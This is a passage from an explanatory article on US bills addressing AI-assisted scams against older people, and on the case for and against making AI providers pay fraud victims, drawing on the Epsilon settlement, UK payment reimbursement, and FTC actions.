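| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Make chatbot companies disclose that users are talking to AI | Introduced, July 2026 |
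| Bill sponsored by Katie Britt | Create a White House office to coordinate work against scams | Introduced, November 2026 |

According to Schoeff, it was unclear in mid-November whether the Senate would act on the two House-passed bills or Britt's bill before the end of the year. Bills that don't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

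The proposals to hold payments and to police advertisements would apply to any scam, with or without AI. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would do less against fraud, because scammers won't add a notice that a model wrote their messages. On the day of the hearing, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly also wrote to the heads of nine AI companies to ask whether the companies design their products with older users in mind and know how many older people use them, according to *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*, from Kelly's office. These questions are reasonable, but they concern older people as customers, and most victims of AI-assisted scams don't use the scammer's chatbot themselves.

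### Should AI providers pay for fraud losses?

None of the bills in the table, as their supporters describe them, would make an AI provider repay a fraud victim. Winters argues that responsibility should fall on the companies best placed to prevent harm, and he opposes any new legal immunity for AI developers. He wants enforcement agencies to examine companies that supply the tools for fraud, including voice cloning.

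The law already punishes some companies that supply scammers. Epsilon, a marketing company, sold lists of vulnerable older Americans to scammers and agreed in 2021 to pay their victims $127.5 million. In the UK, payment firms said that having to repay victims led them to improve their controls, which gives some support for making companies liable. AI companies might similarly spend more on finding scam accounts if each one they missed could cost them money.

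However, the British system works because each payment leaves a record of the two firms that handled it. A scam message doesn't show which model wrote it, and several models may have contributed to one conversation. Even if a victim could identify the model, a court would have to decide whether the scam would have succeeded without it. It probably would have if the message was a fake bank alert that the scammer could have copied.

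Liability could also push scammers towards models that nobody monitors. Hosted providers would have assets worth suing for, so they would have a strong reason to exclude anyone who looked risky. If developers of open-weight models had to pay for misuse they can't detect, they might stop releasing models at all. Hosted providers might also read more private conversations and refuse more honest requests, because they would pay for a missed scam but not for a wrongful refusal.

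These objections are strongest against making providers pay for every loss in which their model played a part, and much weaker when a provider knows that a customer is running a scam and keeps serving him. In 2024 the FTC asked for comments on a similar rule, which would have covered companies that know, or have reason to know, that someone is using their product for impersonation fraud. The agency has since moved away from this approach. In December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy, it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews.

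Requiring companies to take precautions can also avoid having to prove which model caused a loss. Winters wants Congress to require voice-cloning companies to check for consent. A regulator could test whether a company makes these checks before anyone is defrauded, and fine it if it doesn't. The same approach would suit services that make live phone calls, which could be required to verify their business customers and investigate complaints from banks. It would work much less well for short, ambiguous messages.
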